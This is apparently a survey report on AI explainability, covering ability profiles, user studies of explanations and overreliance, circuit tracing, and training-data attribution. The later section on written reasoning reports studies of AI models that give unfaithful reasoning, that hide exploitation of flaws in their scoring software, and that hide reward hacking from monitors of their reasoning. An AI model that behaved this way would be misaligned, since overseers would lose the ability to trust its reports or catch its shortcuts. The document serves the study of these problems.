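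The forest scored 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, averaged over 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones. It scored 81% when the researchers left whole tasks out of its training and 75% when they left out whole benchmarks. Using a model's average score as the prediction gives 50%, because every question gets the same probability. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text matched the forest on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones.

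The forest's probabilities were also close to actual success rates, differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's web page *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That seems to be the paper's figure for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the figure on new tasks is 85%. Both figures measure how well the method's random forest ranks successes above failures, not the share of its predictions that are correct.

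These figures also don't measure how well a person could predict a model's success from its profile. The researchers asked five people to rate questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, so people can understand the scales. But predicting success from 18 numbers is harder, and in the apartment-price experiments people did worse when they saw eight weights than when they saw none. A shorter profile may be enough, since the preprint reports that six of the scales predict success almost as well as all of them.

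A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time on questions at level 4.3 and still fails fairly often at level 4, though readers could also easily assume that it can handle anything up to level 4. It may do even worse on questions that demand several abilities at once, because the calculation leaves out questions on which another demand is higher.

A profile is least reliable where the test had few questions. The scale for understanding other people's minds has only about 300 questions, and few questions on any scale reach level 5. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is much weaker than Fable 5.2. For a stronger model, the curve would have to extend well beyond the levels the questions cover. The questions also include few tasks that require a model to act over many steps, so Epoch might not have learned from a profile that GPT-6 Astra would misread its own failed experiment.

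Demand ratings can also help people choose better examples. In the preprint, leaving out most of the questions with near-duplicate demands produced almost the same profiles as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) likewise uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets for language models. A developer could similarly show users a problem just below the model's ability that it solved and one just above that it failed. Vafa's participants had seen only one answer, with no indication of how close it was to the model's limit. Another experiment would be needed to test whether people generalise better from such a pair.

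## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

A loan officer may know that a model is right about 80% of applicants and still not know whether to follow its advice on a particular application. She could follow advice that is wrong, which is called overreliance, or reject advice that is right. Researchers hope that explanations will help people avoid both mistakes and achieve complementary performance, where a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone.

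For a yes-or-no decision, if a is the model's accuracy, then

accuracy together = a × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose the officer follows 95% of the correct advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice. With a model that is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is 84%, which is better than if she always followed the model. Now suppose an explanation makes her trust the model more, so that she follows all the correct advice but rejects only 25% of the wrong advice. She overrelies more, yet her accuracy rises to 85%. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the same change would lower her accuracy from 73% to 70%. An experiment's result therefore depends partly on how often the model errs. Researchers often include extra errors to observe overreliance, and the models in the next three experiments were right on only about 60% of the test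 cases.

### Similar cases and feature attributions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of explanation in a study of 26 people, most of whom worked in technology or research. Half of them used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had.

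Participants first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with a model's prediction and an explanation, and thought aloud as they decided. For eight cases, the explanation was a feature attribution from LIME. For the other eight, it was the two nearest neighbours in the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

| Condition | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on professions |
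|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Both, with feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Both, with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Only showing similar cases led to clear complementary performance. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Participants must have done more than copy the true answers of the similar cases, which would have given an accuracy of only 63% and 60%, respectively.

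When the model was wrong, people shown feature attributions did worse than they had alone, while people shown similar cases as examples did about as well as before. Examples therefore reduced overreliance compared with feature attributions. But no participants saw the predictions without an explanation, so it's unclear whether examples also reduced overreliance compared with the prediction by itself.

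Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to three kinds of intuition that people used to overrule the model. One is intuition about the outcome. For example, one participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that some truck drivers earn a lot. Feature attributions seemed to interfere with such judgments. One person said that highlighted words made them "think less", and people who saw attributions admitted more often that they had no strong view of their own.

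People also had intuitions about features. Those who saw attributions checked whether the weights looked reasonable, and a few rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with a minor weight. Those who saw similar cases considered which differences between the cases mattered, and some found new clues. One participant noticed that a similar biography mentioned an organisation connected with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

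The remaining kind of intuition is about the AI's limitations. If the model had misjudged both neighbours, people doubted its prediction for the new case. A feature attribution can also give a reason for doubt, when the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancel out, but few people noticed this.

Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that this last kind mattered most. People who saw similar cases made 78 decisions on which the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also misjudged both neighbours, and people answered 20 correctly. In the other 55, they answered only 14 correctly, or 25%, little better than the 21% that people achieved with feature attributions. The model never misjudged both neighbours of a case that it got right, so this warning produced no false alarms, but it was missing for more than two-thirds of the model's errors.

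Participants did not reliably prefer the explanation that helped them. Eleven preferred feature attributions and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature attributions had made better decisions with similar cases. The experiment is better evidence about how people use explanations than about the size of the effects, because it had so few participants and all of them had to think aloud.

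### Counterfactuals for loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a larger experiment in which 288 people recruited online approved or rejected loan applications. One group worked without AI. Another saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information and an explanation, either Shapley values, an anchor rule, three similar past applications or three counterfactuals.

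Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback. The model was right on five of those eight. Each application had eleven features, and most participants knew little about lending.

Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature attributions did not, but their main test only weakly supports this. The odds of a correct decision were 1.48 times as high with counterfactuals (p = 0.015) and 1.40 times as high with feature attributions (p = 0.035), and neither result met their significance threshold of 0.01. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, that means an accuracy of about 60% with counterfactuals and 58% with feature attributions. This difference is far too small to show that one works and the other doesn't. The baseline appears to be the group without AI, so both figures also include any benefit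 from the model's advice.

A follow-up analysis separated the model's correct advice from its wrong advice. The estimated effect of counterfactuals on the log-odds of a correct decision was 0.87, with a further −0.84 when the advice was correct. In a standard analysis, this means an effect of 0.87 when the model is wrong and 0.03 when it is right, so counterfactuals would have helped people mainly by making them reject bad advice. Cau and Spano instead interpret the figures as a general improvement with some confusion when the model was right. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so somebody should repeat the experiment before lenders rely on the result.

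Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions. The similar applications looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactuals but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

People's decisions were more strongly related to the model's confidence than to any explanation. When the model was confident, the odds that people agreed with it were 3.4 times as high. In one case, 85% of participants agreed with the model when it was confident but wrong, while only 44% agreed in another case where it was unsure but right. People may have agreed more with confident predictions partly because the model tends to be confident about clearer applications. Still, a lender that displays a confidence figure should make sure the figure matches how often the model is right.

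### Bird photographs and combined explanations

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested whether people need both kinds of explanation. Their 274 participants identified birds in photographs using a reference picture of each species. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's suggestion and could then change their answer. The model was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

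One group saw only the suggestion, and another also saw a heatmap of Shapley values. A third group saw the two training photographs that the network represented as most similar, without the names of the species. The last group saw similar photographs with heatmaps.

The table separates two kinds of good decision a person can make: replacing her own wrong answer with the model's correct one, and keeping her own correct answer when the model is wrong.

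| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Switched to a correct suggestion | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Participants who saw similar photographs, with or without heatmaps, were significantly more likely to accept correct suggestions than people who saw only heatmaps. But they were significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer than people who saw no explanation. These effects roughly cancelled out, and none of the explanations improved final accuracy. Combining photographs with heatmaps did not help, perhaps because it gave people more to look at without telling them anything new.

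In a second task, participants had to predict the model's suggestion from the explanation. For one photograph that the model got wrong, people who saw two similar photographs of the species it had suggested predicted its answer 34 percentage points more accurately than people who saw a heatmap. This result may not apply to other photographs, but it suggests how examples can help people predict a model and also mislead them. Two pictures of the suggested species make the suggestion easy to guess, and if they look like the bird in question, they also make it convincing. Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which examples that matched a wrong suggestion were especially likely to mislead experts.

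### Whether people see the model's mistakes

Other researchers have also found that examples can do worse than feature attributions. Casolin and colleagues report that, in Wang and Yin's work, feature attributions helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but similar cases did not. According to Cau and Spano, one of Wang and Yin's tasks was to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the attributions were most useful to people who knew something about the subject. Cau and Spano also describe a 2023 stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if they saw examples than if they saw feature attributions or rules.

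Chen and colleagues suggest that Wang and Yin got a different result because of how they chose their examples. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had judged correctly, so participants could not learn from them that the model made mistakes on cases like the one they were deciding. The other experiments can also be sorted by how they chose their examples.

| Experiment | What people learned about the similar cases | Effect of the examples |
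|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The model's prediction and the true answer | Less overreliance than with feature attributions |
| Cau and Spano | The model's prediction only | No measurable effect |
| Casolin and colleagues | Neither | People accepted more correct and more wrong advice |
| Wang and Yin | Only cases that the model got right | Less useful than feature attributions |
| van der Waa and colleagues (insulin) | Situations in which the system's advice had proved correct | People followed the advice more often, right or wrong |

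Examples reduced overreliance only in the experiment where they could reveal the model's errors, and nearly all the benefit there came from cases where the model had misjudged both neighbours. If the loan officer learns that the model approved two similar applicants, she knows only that it is consistent. She has a reason to overrule it if she also learns that both applicants defaulted.

However, the five experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and ways of choosing neighbours, and none varied only whether people saw the true answers. A direct test would show two groups the same neighbours and tell only one group the true answers. There is also evidence that examples can warn people in other ways. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (a different team from the developers of MMD-critic) in which people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw prototypes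 than when they saw feature attributions. The prototypes did not reveal errors, but the researchers asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the case, and a poor match can also be a reason to doubt a prediction.

A true answer is a fact about the world that helps people check the model's output, not strictly an explanation of the model. A lender could add true answers to other kinds of explanation, for example by showing a feature attribution with the model's error rate on applicants with similar attributions. None of these experiments tested that, so similar cases may have helped in one of them more because people saw the outcomes than because they saw the cases.

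### Adjusting the similar cases

Even a close neighbour usually differs from the case in question, and people have to guess how much the differences matter. *Comparables XAI* borrows a solution from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the prices of similar houses for differences in size, condition and location.

The simplest version of the method fits a LIME surrogate around the neighbour and uses its weights for all the adjustments. These weights can be wrong for large changes, as with the refused loan applicant. The researchers' own version, called trace adjustment, moves from the neighbour to the new case in several small steps and follows the model's outputs along the way. It fits a chain of straight segments to those outputs and penalises paths that change many features in one step, change the same feature twice, reverse direction or take very uneven steps.

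In one example from the interface, a similar house had sold for $600,000. The software adjusted it to match the house that the user was valuing:

| Step | Change in price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the sale price | | $600,000 |
| Reduce the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Raise the condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $526,000 |
| Reduce the distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,800 |

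A second house had sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price was $662,300. The software weighted the two houses 46% and 54% by their similarity to the user's house, which produced an estimate of about $620,200.

The user can check each step, and she might well question the last one, because it adds $44,800 for moving a house 80 metres. She could not have noticed this from the sale prices alone. The steps are feature contributions, with a real house as the reference instead of an average one, so the method combines the two kinds of explanation.

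However, the model's own value for the house was lower, at $504,600. Much of the gap arises because the adjustments start from real sale prices, and the model's values for both neighbours were below those prices. Applying the same adjustments to the model's values would still give about $556,000, so the steps follow the model only roughly in this example.

The researchers tested the method on 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries. Each participant saw one to four similar cases with their true values. One group saw no adjustments, one saw a linear formula fitted to the similar cases, one saw linear adjustments and one saw trace adjustments. For each estimate, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

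People who saw trace adjustments made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other groups. The other three groups did about equally well, so linear adjustments were no better than plain examples. Errors fell when people saw two similar cases instead of one, and rose again when they saw four instead of three.

Part of the improvement may have come from participants copying the combined estimate that the interface displayed. In the researchers' separate tests, estimates from trace adjustments were the closest to the true values. One participant in an earlier, smaller study said they checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the displayed price. Copying the estimate would still help a house buyer, but it would not mean that she understood the model better.

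The researchers also interviewed five property professionals, who liked having one change per step because it matched their usual practice. One objected that the houses in the intermediate steps don't exist and have no market price, so relying on them could add uncertainty.

### How much an explanation could help

If an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may be a poor explanation, or there may have been little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to separate these possibilities. They compare three levels of performance:

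- the best that anyone could do without looking at the individual case
- the best that anyone could do using all the features of the case
- the best that anyone could do knowing only what people decided without an explanation

Suppose 70% of a lender's applicants repay. An officer who approves everybody is right 70% of the time. If perfect use of the application forms would make her right 85% of the time, no explanation of the model can raise her accuracy above that. If the decisions officers already make contain enough information to reach 83%, an explanation can add at most two percentage points.

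Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the features and the model's output can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. She would know exactly how the features relate to repayment, so she could work out anything useful in the explanation herself. Such explanations can therefore help only because real people don't make full use of the information they have. A real loan officer doesn't know exactly how income and debt relate to repayment, and she can learn something about it from similar applicants whose outcomes are known.

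In an example based on chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each type of explanation if she couldn't see the patient's data. Nearest neighbours and counterfactuals (here, real patients with a different prediction) were more informative than LIME or Shapley values. But all four contained much less useful information than the patient's data, so a doctor would still need to look at the X-ray.

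They then reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The table shows how much each explanation raised accuracy compared with no explanation.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of important words, from LIME | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

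The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment does not show whether heatmaps or examples are better. The random heatmap contained no information about which words mattered to the model, yet it helped almost as much as the real explanations, so something else must account for much of the improvement. One possibility is that the highlighting made people read more carefully. If Lai and Tan had tested only the real heatmap against no explanation, they could easily have credited the whole ten-point improvement to what people learned about the model.

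People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews without help, which left plenty of room for improvement. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, contained almost no useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. None of the four types of explanation, even those written by experts, changed accuracy by more than about two points. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, so that researchers can predict such a result before running the full experiment.

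### What surveys of user studies conclude

Individual experiments support almost any view of explanations, so it helps to look at many together. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies from five years of major conferences. Explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they actually understood it. About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one found that explanations increased trust.

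Results for joint decisions were mixed too. Several studies found that feature attributions improved people's accuracy, especially on text, while others found no effect. Examples helped in some studies but did not improve accuracy in a study of text classification. A more recent meta-analysis, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly improve people's decisions on average.

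Explanations can help some people and harm others even when their average effect is close to zero. Rong and colleagues describe one study in which explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. In another, experts gained most from examples and novices from feature attributions. Chen and colleagues expected the reverse, since a person who knows little about a subject can still notice that the model misjudged two similar cases. In their experiment, the five participants who did worst alone improved from 44% to 53% with examples, but five people are too few to settle the question.

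Rong and colleagues advise researchers to include a group that sees no explanation. If an experiment only compares explanations with each other, one will always score best, even if none helps. The *Comparables XAI* experiment had no such group, so it can't show whether people would have done as well with the model's estimate alone.

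## Tracing a language model's reasoning

Most of the experiments above concern models that classify cases or estimate a number. A language model writes text, so a user can also ask it how it reached an answer. Researchers can check its reply by tracing the computation inside the model, which gives a model-based explanation, or by looking for the training documents that shaped the answer, which gives an example-based one. They have tried both on simple arithmetic, though with different models.

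### Building an attribution graph

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. An MLP layer consists of many units called neurons, each with its own activation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe a computation neuron by neuron.

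Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by studying a stand-in for the model. They call the stand-in's units "features", but these are parts of a computation, unlike features of an input such as income, so "internal features" is a clearer name. The researchers use them to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one token of its answer:

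1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Each of its internal features takes a weighted sum of the numbers entering one layer and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. If y is a layer's true output and ŷ the imitation, training minimises the sum over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖², plus a penalty for active internal features. The penalty keeps most of them at zero.
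2. For the text they want to study, they replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and keep the attention patterns that the model actually used. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the model's output.
3. They draw arrows between internal features. The strength of an arrow from s to t is the activation of s × the weight from s to t, and the arrows into t add up to its input.
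4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output and group the remaining internal features by hand. Removing nine-tenths of them typically loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The third step uses the same arithmetic as the loan formula, where income's contribution was its value times its weight. But here the contributions pass through many stages, and people have to work out what each unit stands for.

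### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

When the model adds 36 and 59, its graph contains two main routes to the answer. One approximates the sum, with internal features for "near 36" and "near 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

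The model needs the intermediate unit for the pair of digits because a single unit cannot recognise a sum directly. Suppose a unit's input is p(a) + q(b), where a and b are the two digits, and it should respond exactly when they add up to 5. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must both pass the threshold. Together, these two inputs have the same total as p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of those must pass it too, and the unit would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

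The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested its explanation on the model itself. When they suppressed the internal features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as expected if it still estimated the size correctly but worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. The experiments confirm that the two routes are largely separate, but the explanation is not exact.

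Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph contains no sign of it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned the mechanism it uses to add. Because the answer was right, believing the explanation would do little harm to a user who only wanted to know whether the model could add, but it would mislead her about the mistakes the model might make. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, whereas a fault in the approximate route could produce other wrong answers ending in 5.

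### How much of the computation a graph recovers

Without the error nodes, the stand-in only roughly reproduces the original model. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on text where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph's influence on the output they can trace back to words in the prompt. In one example they could trace 61%, and the other 39% began at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Internal features and words accounted for 80% of the inputs to the important steps in that graph, but the unexplained share grows along a chain of steps, so two consecutive steps that are each 80% explained are only 64% explained together.

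Longer chains are also less reliable because, when the researchers altered the stand-in and the real model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged after that. For pairs of internal features, the graph's prediction of how much the first influences the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first off. The graph is accurate enough to suggest experiments, but a regulator should not accept it as evidence about a model unless someone has run those experiments.

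Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computed. The method also leaves out attention, so a graph can include information that moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

Researchers have since asked whether they need a stand-in. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced computations directly through raw MLP neurons. They found that they could describe a computation with as few active neurons as active units in sparse autoencoders, another common way of learning internal features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but that team kept only neurons above a fixed activation level, so the two results may depend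 partly on how each team selected neurons.

Later work has strengthened the case for neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function and that researchers misread the early evidence against them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them.

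Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining how a model handles one token means combining many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues tested one model and kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, which raised its loss by just 2.9%. The post repeats the measurement on 23 models and finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. If that pattern holds, a full account of one token gets longer as models grow.

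Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

### Names that come from examples

Researchers have to name a model's internal features themselves, because the weights don't contain labels such as "ends in 6". They usually collect the texts that activate a feature most, look for what the texts have in common and write a label. They may also check which words the feature makes more likely. An attribution graph is therefore a model-based explanation whose labels come from examples. Whoever writes those labels has to generalise from examples, as the loan applicant does from a few past cases.

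The choice of texts can mislead researchers who label a neuron by the texts that activate it most. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. For example, a neuron might respond most to final scores in a collection of sports reports and to quantities of flour in a collection of recipes. Each set of examples looks consistent on its own, so a researcher with only one collection has no reason to doubt a label based on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

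A label can also omit a unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron is simpler to describe by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it.

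The addition case largely avoids the illusion because the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, rather than a sample, and plotted when each internal feature was active. The plots fully describe each feature's activity on those sums. However, the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that has little to do with sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped the model work out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A label based only on arithmetic would have been accurate but much too narrow.

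### Ranking five million documents

An attribution graph can show that a model contains a unit for 6 + 9, but not which texts the model learned this from. Researchers use influence functions to identify those texts. Grosse and colleagues first made them practical for large language models in 2023, with models of up to about 50 billion weights. They found that larger models drew on documents more abstractly related to the output, while smaller models depended more on documents with similar wording.

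Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same approach to ask whether models look up answers or work them out. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that required reasoning. The reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, linear equations, and slopes of lines through two points. Ranking all the training text for even one question would take about as much computation as training the model, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

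The researchers then searched the 500 documents that most influenced each answer for the answer itself. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

Documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often described the method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. One such document was a short program that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This mostly did not happen for factual questions, or for control questions that resembled the reasoning ones but needed no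 reasoning.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures and did not simply retrieve answers, but the evidence is stronger for some tasks than others. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but ranked outside the top 500, so the models apparently had answers available but relied on them little. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps. The absence of slope answers from the top 500 is therefore weak evidence, since the sample may have contained hardly any. The better evidence for slopes is that the same documents helped across questions.

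The sample is also a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside it, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. When Yu and colleagues planted 50 documents that taught the same fact, standard influence methods missed most of them. Arithmetic appears in far more than 50 documents, so a ranking like this is better for identifying the kind of text that matters than for finding every example of it.

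These results, which identified documents that teach a method, can be consistent with the graph for 36 + 59, which showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use the method it described. A model could learn from documents how to write out a calculation and still use an unrelated mechanism to produce each number in it. The models in the first study wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the steps as well as the final answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer in one word.

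A graph can give more direct evidence of whether a model retrieved a particular answer or reasoned its way to it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated internal features for Texas and then for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so it was using the intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which means the model was reasoning and taking a shortcut at the same time. This would be hard to see from a list of influential documents.

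### Passages that match the answer

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word, and shows them to the user. Its developers do not claim that these passages caused the answer.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "contributive" attribution, which identifies the data that shaped a behaviour, from "corroborative" attribution, which identifies sources that support an output. OLMoTrace is closer to corroborative attribution, although a passage that matches the output can be false. If OLMoTrace found "36 + 59 = 95" in the training data, the user could confirm that the passage existed, but not that the model had copied it. The paper also notes that the documents that influence a model's output of a fact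 often do not state that fact, and may only make the model more likely to produce certain names or relations.

A matching passage from the training data is more useful than an influence score to someone who wants to check a claim or suspects the model of copying, because they can read the passage and judge for themselves. However, finding a match requires searching the full training data, which most developers of leading models do not publish.

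### What the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike the explanation of 36 + 59, which came after the answer, this reasoning can affect the result, because the model uses its earlier steps as input when it generates the rest. The reasoning can still be a false account of how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (it is about 0.755), as if it had calculated this, but according to the graph it had divided the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. When the problem contained the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it got 8 for the root whatever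 answer they suggested.

This is strong evidence of unfaithful reasoning in one artificial case, where the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. Varying the suggested answer gave much the same result as the graph and requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also showed how the model got to 0.8, but not why it used the hint at all, since that depends on attention.

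Graphs can be more useful when a model has learned to conceal something. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scores models' answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues then examined this model using 100 short texts on different topics. One internal feature that represented the flaws was active for all 100 texts when they were presented as conversations, but for only one when they were not. The model had learned that the scoring software favoured certain behaviours, including adding an unrequested rhyme to a poem. Suppressing the feature and related ones reduced the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

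Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the scoring process could see the model's reasoning. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

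If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so unmentioned hacks increased from 11 to 46. A person who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, from 89 hacks to 80. In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

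Even honest written reasoning is less informative if the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models whose mechanisms are graphed above are far weaker than these, and methods that explained a quarter of prompts in 2025 may not do as well on the newer models.

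In Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of training. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading for signs of trouble, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Tracing concepts to documents

An ordinary influence function starts from one particular output, so it tends to find documents with similar wording. A developer may care about something broader, such as why a model gives malicious advice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine the two kinds of explanation to answer such questions. They first find a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". They then estimate which training examples most affect how strongly the model activates that direction:

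influence of z on the concept = ∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for a test input x. This is the usual influence formula, except that the gradient of the concept's activation replaces the gradient of the loss on one output.

To test Concept Influence, researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers ranked the examples by influence, removed the most influential ones and retrained the model. Of the ranking methods they compared, Concept Influence reduced the model's "evil" score most on all four datasets.

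They also tried two shortcuts. The simpler one, called a vector filter, drops the gradients and scores each training example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the example itself activates the concept. The other, called projection difference, starts with the same score and subtracts the score of the response the model would have given before fine-tuning.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
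|---|---|
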